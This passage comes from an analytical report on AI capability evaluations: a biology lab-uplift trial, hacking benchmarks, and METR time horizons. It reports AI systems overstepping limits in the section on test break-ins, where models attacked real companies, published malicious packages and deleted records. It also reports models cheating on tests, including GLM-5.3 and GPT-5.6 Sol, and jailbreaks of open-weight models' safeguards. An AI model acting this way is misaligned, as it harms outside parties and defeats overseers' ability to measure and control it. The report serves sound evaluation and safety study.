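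Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty of the 77 were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| Median forecast | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
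| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people with AI would succeed. Their forecast of 27% was far too high, since four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%. Their forecast of how much AI would help in relative terms could still be right. Their median forecasts imply a ratio of 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

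The virologists did worst, although they know the most about the work. There were only 17 of them, so the difference between the groups could be partly chance. People who have practised a skill for years may also forget how hard it was to learn.

After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They counted an outbreak as large if it caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They had also said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without. So they thought a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double the risk. This is reasonable if laboratory work is only one of several obstacles. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher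 Steph Guerra points out that an attacker would also have to obtain materials, turn the agent into a weapon and release it.

### Tacit knowledge

The laboratory trial and the study of written tasks used much the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between models can't explain why AI helped so much more with written tasks than with laboratory work. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing, such as recognising at a glance that cells look unhealthy.

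Participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show the hand movements involved. Over time, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it had.

The standard historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had a lot of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent it had made. Its biological programme, led by a man who had studied virology at graduate school, tried several times to spread disease, but none of these attempts is known to have killed anyone. An analyst who counted the cult's money and scientists would have expected much more from that programme.

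Lack of practical skill was probably part of why the cult failed, but it is hard to separate from secrecy, haste and bad management. In one attempt in 1993, the cult released a harmless vaccine strain, which looks more like an error of knowledge or judgement than clumsy laboratory work.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a complicated procedure reliably, and years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures in experiments. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and conclude that society should not rely on inexperience for protection.

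To show that the basic skills are common, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter a yearly genetic engineering competition. Most of those students had teachers, so these figures are weak evidence of what someone could do alone. The trial is better evidence. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher or AI, a skill biologists have traditionally learned from a mentor. But fewer than one in five assembled the DNA or produced the virus, so eight weeks were not enough for most of them to learn everything they needed.

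AI models may themselves lack the judgement that takes years to acquire. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked them what to do next, in *LabBench*. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. A good scientist might sometimes have chosen differently, so a perfect score may not be a realistic standard. The agents did better with a one-sentence hint, so they seem to have had relevant knowledge that they failed to apply, much like the trial's participants.

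Laboratory robots could replace some of the manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models on computer-based biology tasks, and leading models match or exceed experts on them. It also reports that a laboratory robot joined pieces of DNA by running a program that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote. Someone with such a robot would need less practice at handling liquids, but would still need enough judgement to notice when the robot's results were wrong.

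### Wrong advice

The trial's clearest gain from AI was in growing cells, which depends heavily on technique. AI gave no advantage in assembling DNA, which begins with choosing the right pieces and a method for joining them, a problem anyone can solve at a computer. Tacit knowledge does not explain this pattern very well, because if a lack of manual skill had been the main obstacle, AI should have helped least with the most physical work.

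In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice about that choice. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials, but many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

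| AI group, assembling DNA | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 of the 56 people started with the right pieces and so could have succeeded. Twelve of them did, which is a success rate of 41% for the physical part of the task. Counting all 56 people gives 21%.

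If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people in the AI group (32%) would have succeeded, compared with 18% in the internet group. This estimate is generous, because people who noticed bad advice were probably also more careful in the laboratory. But it suggests that correct advice alone could have produced a fairly large uplift on this task instead of none.

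An earlier, smaller trial had similar problems. In 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that also does biology, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless human protein. Some had an AI model and the others had only the internet. Those with AI did somewhat better, but with ten people the difference could easily have been luck. Wrong answers from the model also delayed some of its users. The study is more useful as practice for larger trials than as evidence of how much AI helps.

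### Old models and inexperienced users

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes that misled the participants and cope better with badly worded questions. These improvements are a serious objection to relying on the trial today. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and by late 2026 all the models it used were out of date.

However, checking whether newer models give better advice is another test on paper. Better advice removes one known reason for failure, but people who got past that step could still fail at the next, and only 18% of the AI group produced the virus. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude just that future trials could find more uplift, which seems right.

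The participants were also not very good at using AI. They had four hours of training and sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph could help a remote adviser work out why an experiment was failing. Novices have little chance of spotting a plausible mistake, and Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

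It is less clear that using AI more would have helped. People who used it heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. Knowing what to ask probably matters more than the number of questions.

METR points out that after a model is released, users can learn and other companies can build better tools around it. The uplift from the model can therefore rise while its test score stays the same, which matters for anyone using the trial to set safeguards. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs itself, but it can't recall an open-weight model. RAND found that removing the safeguards from several open-weight models was cheap and easy, and that the models' capabilities were close to those of leading models.

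### Whether to test experts

Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to test. Experts can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers, so a better model should help them first. If regulators wait until untrained students succeed, experts may already have had dangerous help for some time. Past attackers also tended to have training. Aum's scientists did, and the FBI concluded that a senior American biodefence researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

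The argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. The United States has more than 300 million people, of whom perhaps 200,000 have a doctorate in biology. If the same tiny fraction of people with and without the doctorate wanted to cause mass death, there would be about 1,500 times as many would-be attackers without one. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose equal danger. That is quite possible if a novice's chance is close to zero, but it becomes less plausible as AI raises that chance. Regulators therefore need to test both groups, because tests of experts give an earlier warning and tests of novices show when the number of capable people is about to grow very large.

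So far the evidence on experts comes from written work. In 2026, Anthropic tested biologists with PhD-level training, some using its Claude Mythos Preview model and others only the internet. Those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for the others, but even the best plans were not fully workable. In a 2024 trial with GPT-4, OpenAI found that experts gained more accuracy than students, though neither gain was statistically significant. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also suggests that uplift may depend on how much the user already knows.

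There do not appear to be any finished laboratory trials with experts or with 2026 models. The closest is a study in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. It compared how much Reflection's Beam model and Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped novices write a laboratory plan, which nobody then carried out. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help, but the sample was small and had a large outlier, so that conclusion is too strong. The company says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

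### When a test score is still useful

Written tests used to be good at ruling out danger. A model that knew less virology than a virologist probably couldn't replace one, regardless of laboratory results. A lack of biological knowledge was evidence against danger, much as a lack of enriched uranium is. Models now outscore experts on most of these tests, so a high score no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from one that would leave most novices unable to keep their cells alive.

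METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using the results to interpret the written tests that developers can give every new model. Time is a bigger obstacle to laboratory trials than money. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology test.

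Repeating the trial with the same number of people might reveal little. After learning the 2025 results, forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, which a trial of 153 people could not distinguish from no effect. Researchers would need well over 400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from the internet group's 6.6%. It would be cheaper to give participants more time, so that more of them finish, or to use progress through the steps as the main outcome from the start.

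## General scores, hacking tests and break-ins to real systems

Hacking needs no laboratory, and researchers now have some evidence about every step between a model's general score and real attacks. Some of that evidence came by accident in 2026, when models broke into real companies while taking hacking tests.

### One common factor

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and the average rank correlation of 0.79 that Zhu found is enough to show that a single number per model, called a common factor, accounts for most of the variation in rankings. If $n$ benchmarks have an average correlation of $\bar r$, the best common factor accounts for at least

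$$\frac{1+(n-1)\bar r}{n}$$

of the variation. With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, that is 81%.

A common factor doesn't have to be one underlying ability. Taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Newer models likewise tend to be built with more compute and better methods, which raises most of their scores together.

*Safetywashing* (2024), a study by Ren and colleagues, gave dozens of chat models a general capability score and correlated it with their results on safety benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the general score, and many did with training compute. Ren and colleagues worried mainly that developers could pass off ordinary progress as progress on safety, but a high correlation is useful to someone who wants early warning of danger. Knowledge of hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking rose closely with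 general capability, while resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) did not. As the study warns, a low correlation proves little; a test that measured nothing would also have one.

The models in that study are long out of date. Newer results from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) show both the common factor and its limits. CAISI tested seven models from 2025 on knowledge, programming and hacking:

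| Model | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Programming (SWE-bench Verified) | Hacking (CVE-Bench) | Hacking (Cybench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.8 | 63.0 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 90.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | 85.5 | 42.6 | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 89.3 | 56.2 | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.0 | 54.8 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 89.0 | 44.6 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
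| DeepSeek R1 | 87.5 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

The models' scores are within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, but span 57 points on Cybench, a hacking test. The two tests rank the models similarly except for gpt-oss, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI that ranks last on MMLU-Pro and second on Cybench. Including it lowers the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.35. A regulator who used MMLU-Pro to decide which models to examine for hacking ability would have skipped the model with the second-highest Cybench score.

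A general test tracks hacking scores better when it tests skills closer to hacking. Programming scores have a rank correlation of 0.89 with CVE-Bench, higher than the 0.79 between the two hacking tests. These figures are rough because they cover only seven models, but they give little support to the idea that both hacking tests cleanly measure a separate hacking ability.

### Open-weight models lag further in hacking

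Open-weight models seem to be further behind closed models in hacking than they are in general, which suggests that a general score doesn't capture everything. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the general lag at four months in May 2026, so the hacking lag was about 1.6 times as long. The hacking lag was also about twice Raschka's more recent figure of three months for the general lag, but that figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released after Lee and Barry made their comparison.

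The size of the lag depends on the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on short tasks, the same as Epoch AI's figure for the general lag, but nearly seven months behind in a simulated company network.

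Hacking ability is rising so fast that a lag of a few months matters. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks about 55% as long, and one six and a half months behind about 38% as long.

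Distillation might explain part of the extra lag, as The Decoder suggests in its report on a joint test by AISI and CAISI. The test measured how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could build working attacks from known flaws in a web browser. The leading American models averaged about 76%. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the American models, and could not complete the hardest levels. American companies block many requests for attack code, so a developer that trained on their models' answers would get plenty of ordinary programming and much less hacking. Several other explanations would also fit the result, such as less spending on hacking data.

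Moonshot has since widened this gap on purpose. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and practice environments. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. Moonshot says the model kept its general programming skills. A regulator who estimated its hacking ability from its general score would therefore have overestimated it.

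Filtering removed only about a sixth of the model's gain over its predecessor. The previous model scored 33%, according to The Next Web (October 2026), so ordinary progress added 57.5 points and filtering removed 9.5. Filtering also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which would matter more in a long attack where every step has to work. But anyone can download the model and train it further, including on the kind of material that Moonshot removed, so a determined attacker could probably raise the released model's score of 81%.

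### Short tasks and simulated networks

Most hacking tests are short puzzles in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. AISI uses 70 short tasks to compare models over time. Eighteen suit technical people with little security experience, and the eight hardest usually require an expert with ten years' practice. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's limited suite, so it can't be used to measure how much better the next model is.

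AISI also builds simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One, "The Last Ones", is a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur more than a third of the time, so this is weak evidence about which is better. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

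A model can do very well on short tasks and still fail in a network, because errors accumulate. If each of 32 steps succeeded independently with probability $p$, the whole attack would succeed with probability $p^{32}$:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99.5% | 85% |

A rise in per-step success from 90% to 98.4% would look modest on a short test, but in the network it takes a model from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding. In real attempts, a single failure matters less because the model can retry the step. Later steps also take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger model up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

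Kimi K3 also finished "The Last Ones", although it was much worse than American models at building attacks on a browser. An analyst who looked only at that network would put Kimi K3 in the same class as the first American models to complete it, but the browser result does not support that conclusion. The network is probably closer to an ordinary intrusion, and the browser test closer to the work of an elite attacker.

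Scores also depend on how much computing testers let a model use. The research company Lyptus measured the length of hacking task that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete with a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when testers raised the limit from two million to ten million tokens per task. Lyptus found that the length was doubling every 5.7 months across new models, so raising the limit had the same effect as about ten months of progress. An official who compares two published scores needs to know the token limit used for each.

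Forecasts have been even less reliable. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the task length was doubling every eight months, which implies a 2.8-fold increase in a year. Three months later it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which implies a 5.9-fold increase, and the two leading models of the spring then exceeded that trend. AISI cautioned against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure.

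### What the tests leave out

AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, none of the usual defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The tests also start with the attacker already inside the network. AISI therefore said in May that its results did not show how models would perform against defended company systems.

The missing alarms matter most when a model can try repeatedly. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In a simulation, a failed attempt costs only computing, which AISI put at about $85 a run for Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2. Any failed attempt on a real network might lead someone to shut the attacker out.

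On the other hand, many real targets are easier than the tests. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that real attacks are much simpler than most hacking puzzles, because criminals want easy money and flaws that are years old still work well enough for them. If he is right, the hardest tests mainly measure the ability to attack well-defended targets, and a model that fails them could still be quite useful for common crime.

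A high score can also overstate skill. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers in some tests. Cheating would make a mathematics exam score worthless, but it is harder to interpret in hacking, where finding a way round the rules is a large part of the job. Still, finding the answer in a badly built test does not show that a model can break into anything else.

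Tests on real software, which wasn't designed as a puzzle, avoid some of these problems. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that were already public but had not reached users. Ordinary criminals could afford that. The researchers did not attack anyone, though, so the result doesn't show how many users an attacker would have reached before they received the update.

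### Break-ins during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The models were also running without the safeguards that block hacking in the released versions.

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
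| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Entered outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered outside systems after failing to abort its task |

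The problem is not limited to one developer or one faulty set-up. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Record reported in September that Google's Gemini had breached three. Anthropic's assessment also refers to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

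These incidents are good evidence that the skills measured by hacking tests carry over to real systems, but they don't provide a success rate. Anthropic found the first three by searching 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Dividing three by that number wouldn't give a success rate, because most of those runs presumably never involved an attack on a real system. Some of the victims were also systems that happened to install the package or had the wrong name, rather than targets chosen in advance.

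The incidents also depended on whether a model will attack a system without permission, which hacking scores don't measure. Anthropic describes the internal research model as roughly equal to Mythos 5 in capability, but the research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, while Mythos 5 continued despite considerable evidence that its target was real. The research model's stopping may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

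Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has now added such an exercise, but this only tests for a failure the company already knows about.

Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was also too generous. In July it treated them mostly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It then reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote, which was only a proxy for how the model would act.

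Anthropic did not identify the January Opus 4.6 incident until August. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Its tests suggest that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three main incidents, so a model's hacking score is a poor guide to what the public version will do for an attacker.

### Safeguards and access

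A skilled model does more harm if attackers can use it freely. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's own models, which can also carry out sophisticated attacks by themselves. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai had delayed publishing the weights while it finished its safety work.

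The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government tests of other open-weight models had similar results. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block attack work in the joint British and American test, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Two models with the same hacking score can therefore carry very different risks. Fasano and colleagues add that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too.

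### Twice as many flaws

The number of reported software flaws has risen sharply. Security organisations record publicly reported flaws in a shared catalogue called CVE. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). CVE.ICU counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI.

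Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* that the share of flaws that attackers use has stayed near 1.4%. When the total doubles and the share stays constant, the number of flaws that attackers use also doubles. For example, 1.4% of 50,000 flaws is 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400.

The actual increase since 2025 is smaller, because the share was higher then. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) gives VulnCheck's 2025 figure as 884 newly exploited flaws, about 1.8% of that year's total. By mid-November 2026 the figure was 1,363. Other organisations have stricter or narrower definitions and so get much smaller numbers, but all of them show an increase:

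| | 2025 | 2026 so far | Change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws published (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 (mid-November) | +134% |
| Exploited, VulnCheck | 884 | 1,363 (mid-November) | +78% |
| Exploited, Google | 127 | 141 (end of August) | +67% |
| Exploited, CISA | 245 | 283 (early November) | +36% |

Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026) reports the Google figures, which cover flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports the figures from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

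Most of the increase appears to have come in the second half of 2026. VulnCheck identified nearly 500 exploited flaws from January to June, or about 80 a month, which leaves more than 860 for the next four and a half months, or about 190 a month. The 1.4% share doesn't show this acceleration because the number of published flaws was also rising.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit is a questionable measure. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, deliberately doesn't calculate it, because more organisations can now add entries to the catalogue, which raises the number of published flaws even if software and attackers haven't changed. Some of the flaws exploited in 2026 also date from earlier years. The number of exploited flaws is a better guide to harm, although it counts a flaw once whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand.

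It is much less clear how much of the increase is due to AI. Google's researchers think attackers are mostly getting faster at exploiting flaws that are already public, possibly with AI's help. Attacks on flaws that the software's makers didn't know about rose only from eight to 11 a month, though there were 22 in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses the view that the wave of serious disclosures in October was when AI's hacking risks began to materialise. But disclosures are reports of flaws, so a large number in one month could mean that defenders did well.

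So far, attackers have exploited flaws found with AI about as often as other flaws. They had used 14 of 1,061 by the end of June, or 1.3%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. However, some of these flaws are exploited quickly. After an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within a week.

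### Finding flaws and fixing them

Finding more flaws protects users only if somebody fixes them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations the company's strongest models to search important software for flaws. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings by mid-2026, but only 126 of them had become public CVE entries, and attackers had exploited one of those. By 9 November, VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVE entries, about 0.5% of the year's total.

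Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models found. In November, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. On those figures, about 4% were fixed. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger, so 4% is likely too low. Even so, judging the project by its 23,000 findings would give a very different picture of its benefits.

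The slowest step limits progress here, as it did in Iran's weapons work. If maintainers can fix 200 flaws a month, a model that finds 2,000 a month protects users no faster than one that finds 200, unless it also helps write the fixes or pick out the flaws that matter most. Picking well could help a lot, because Microsoft has linked only about 2,000 of the nearly 383,000 flaws disclosed since 1999 to real attacks, according to Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*.

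Fixes also take time to reach the machines that need them. In Microsoft's data, half of Windows workstations take more than about two weeks to install a fix, Windows servers take more than a month, and network equipment can go unpatched for over a year. Meanwhile, attackers can learn from the fix where the flaw was. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

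Installing fixes faster carries its own risks. In November, Reuters reported that security experts and American officials suspected hurried fixes of contributing to recent failures in banking, travel and office systems (Boursorama carries the article in French as *Selon les experts, les correctifs à l'ère de l'IA*). The causes were still unclear, but one security executive said that companies were installing emergency fixes within hours, often without full testing.

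## Coding and research tests and the automation of AI research

Fixing software flaws takes programming skill, which AI companies also rely on to build their next models. A model that speeds up AI research helps its developer produce a better model sooner, which may speed up research further. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system would design its own successor without human help. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that this had not happened yet but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Dangerous abilities in hacking and biology would then also arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them.

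How much AI speeds up research depends on the work it can't do. Suppose coding takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The team's research then goes only about 1.8 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.05)). Even instant coding would only double the pace, because people would still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results. A coding test can therefore show that AI helps researchers, but not that it could replace them.

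### The time horizon

The best-known measure of how well AI handles long pieces of work is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. The length is how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model works, which is usually several times less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
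2. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed (using the geometric mean). If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate.
3. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.
4. METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

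The curve has the same shape as the one Ho and colleagues use for benchmarks. For a task that takes people a time $t$,

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. If $h$ is 12 hours and $\beta$ is 0.6, roughly what METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply, the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. So a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours can still fail one time in five at tasks that take a person about an hour.

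On tasks about as long as its own time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task.

The horizon has grown very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about four minutes for GPT-4. METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days if the trend starts in 2023.

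### Too few long tasks

The latest published estimates are much less precise than the early ones.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
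| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, because without failures the data set no upper limit on the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those 31. Only five tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

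With so few long tasks, small choices in method can change the estimated horizon a lot. In an analysis of its own method, METR (2026) found that leaving out the tasks it had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks. METR also altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell to nine hours even though the model's results were now strictly better. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

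METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are also rough, with about 80% falling within a factor of four of the true time. The tasks with the longest estimates probably take less time than estimated, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up in that group.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the reanalysis did not vary the tasks, and when METR changed them in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

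Each doubling of task length may not add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as they lengthen from two minutes to 30, but do get harder beyond that. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the line on METR's chart assumes that the step from week-long to month-long tasks is about as hard as the step from tasks of a few hours to day-long ones.

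GPT-5.6 Sol has three estimates for a different reason. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on tasks a computer can check but were weaker at tasks that need judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. However, Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on such work,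 while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

### From passing tests to useful code

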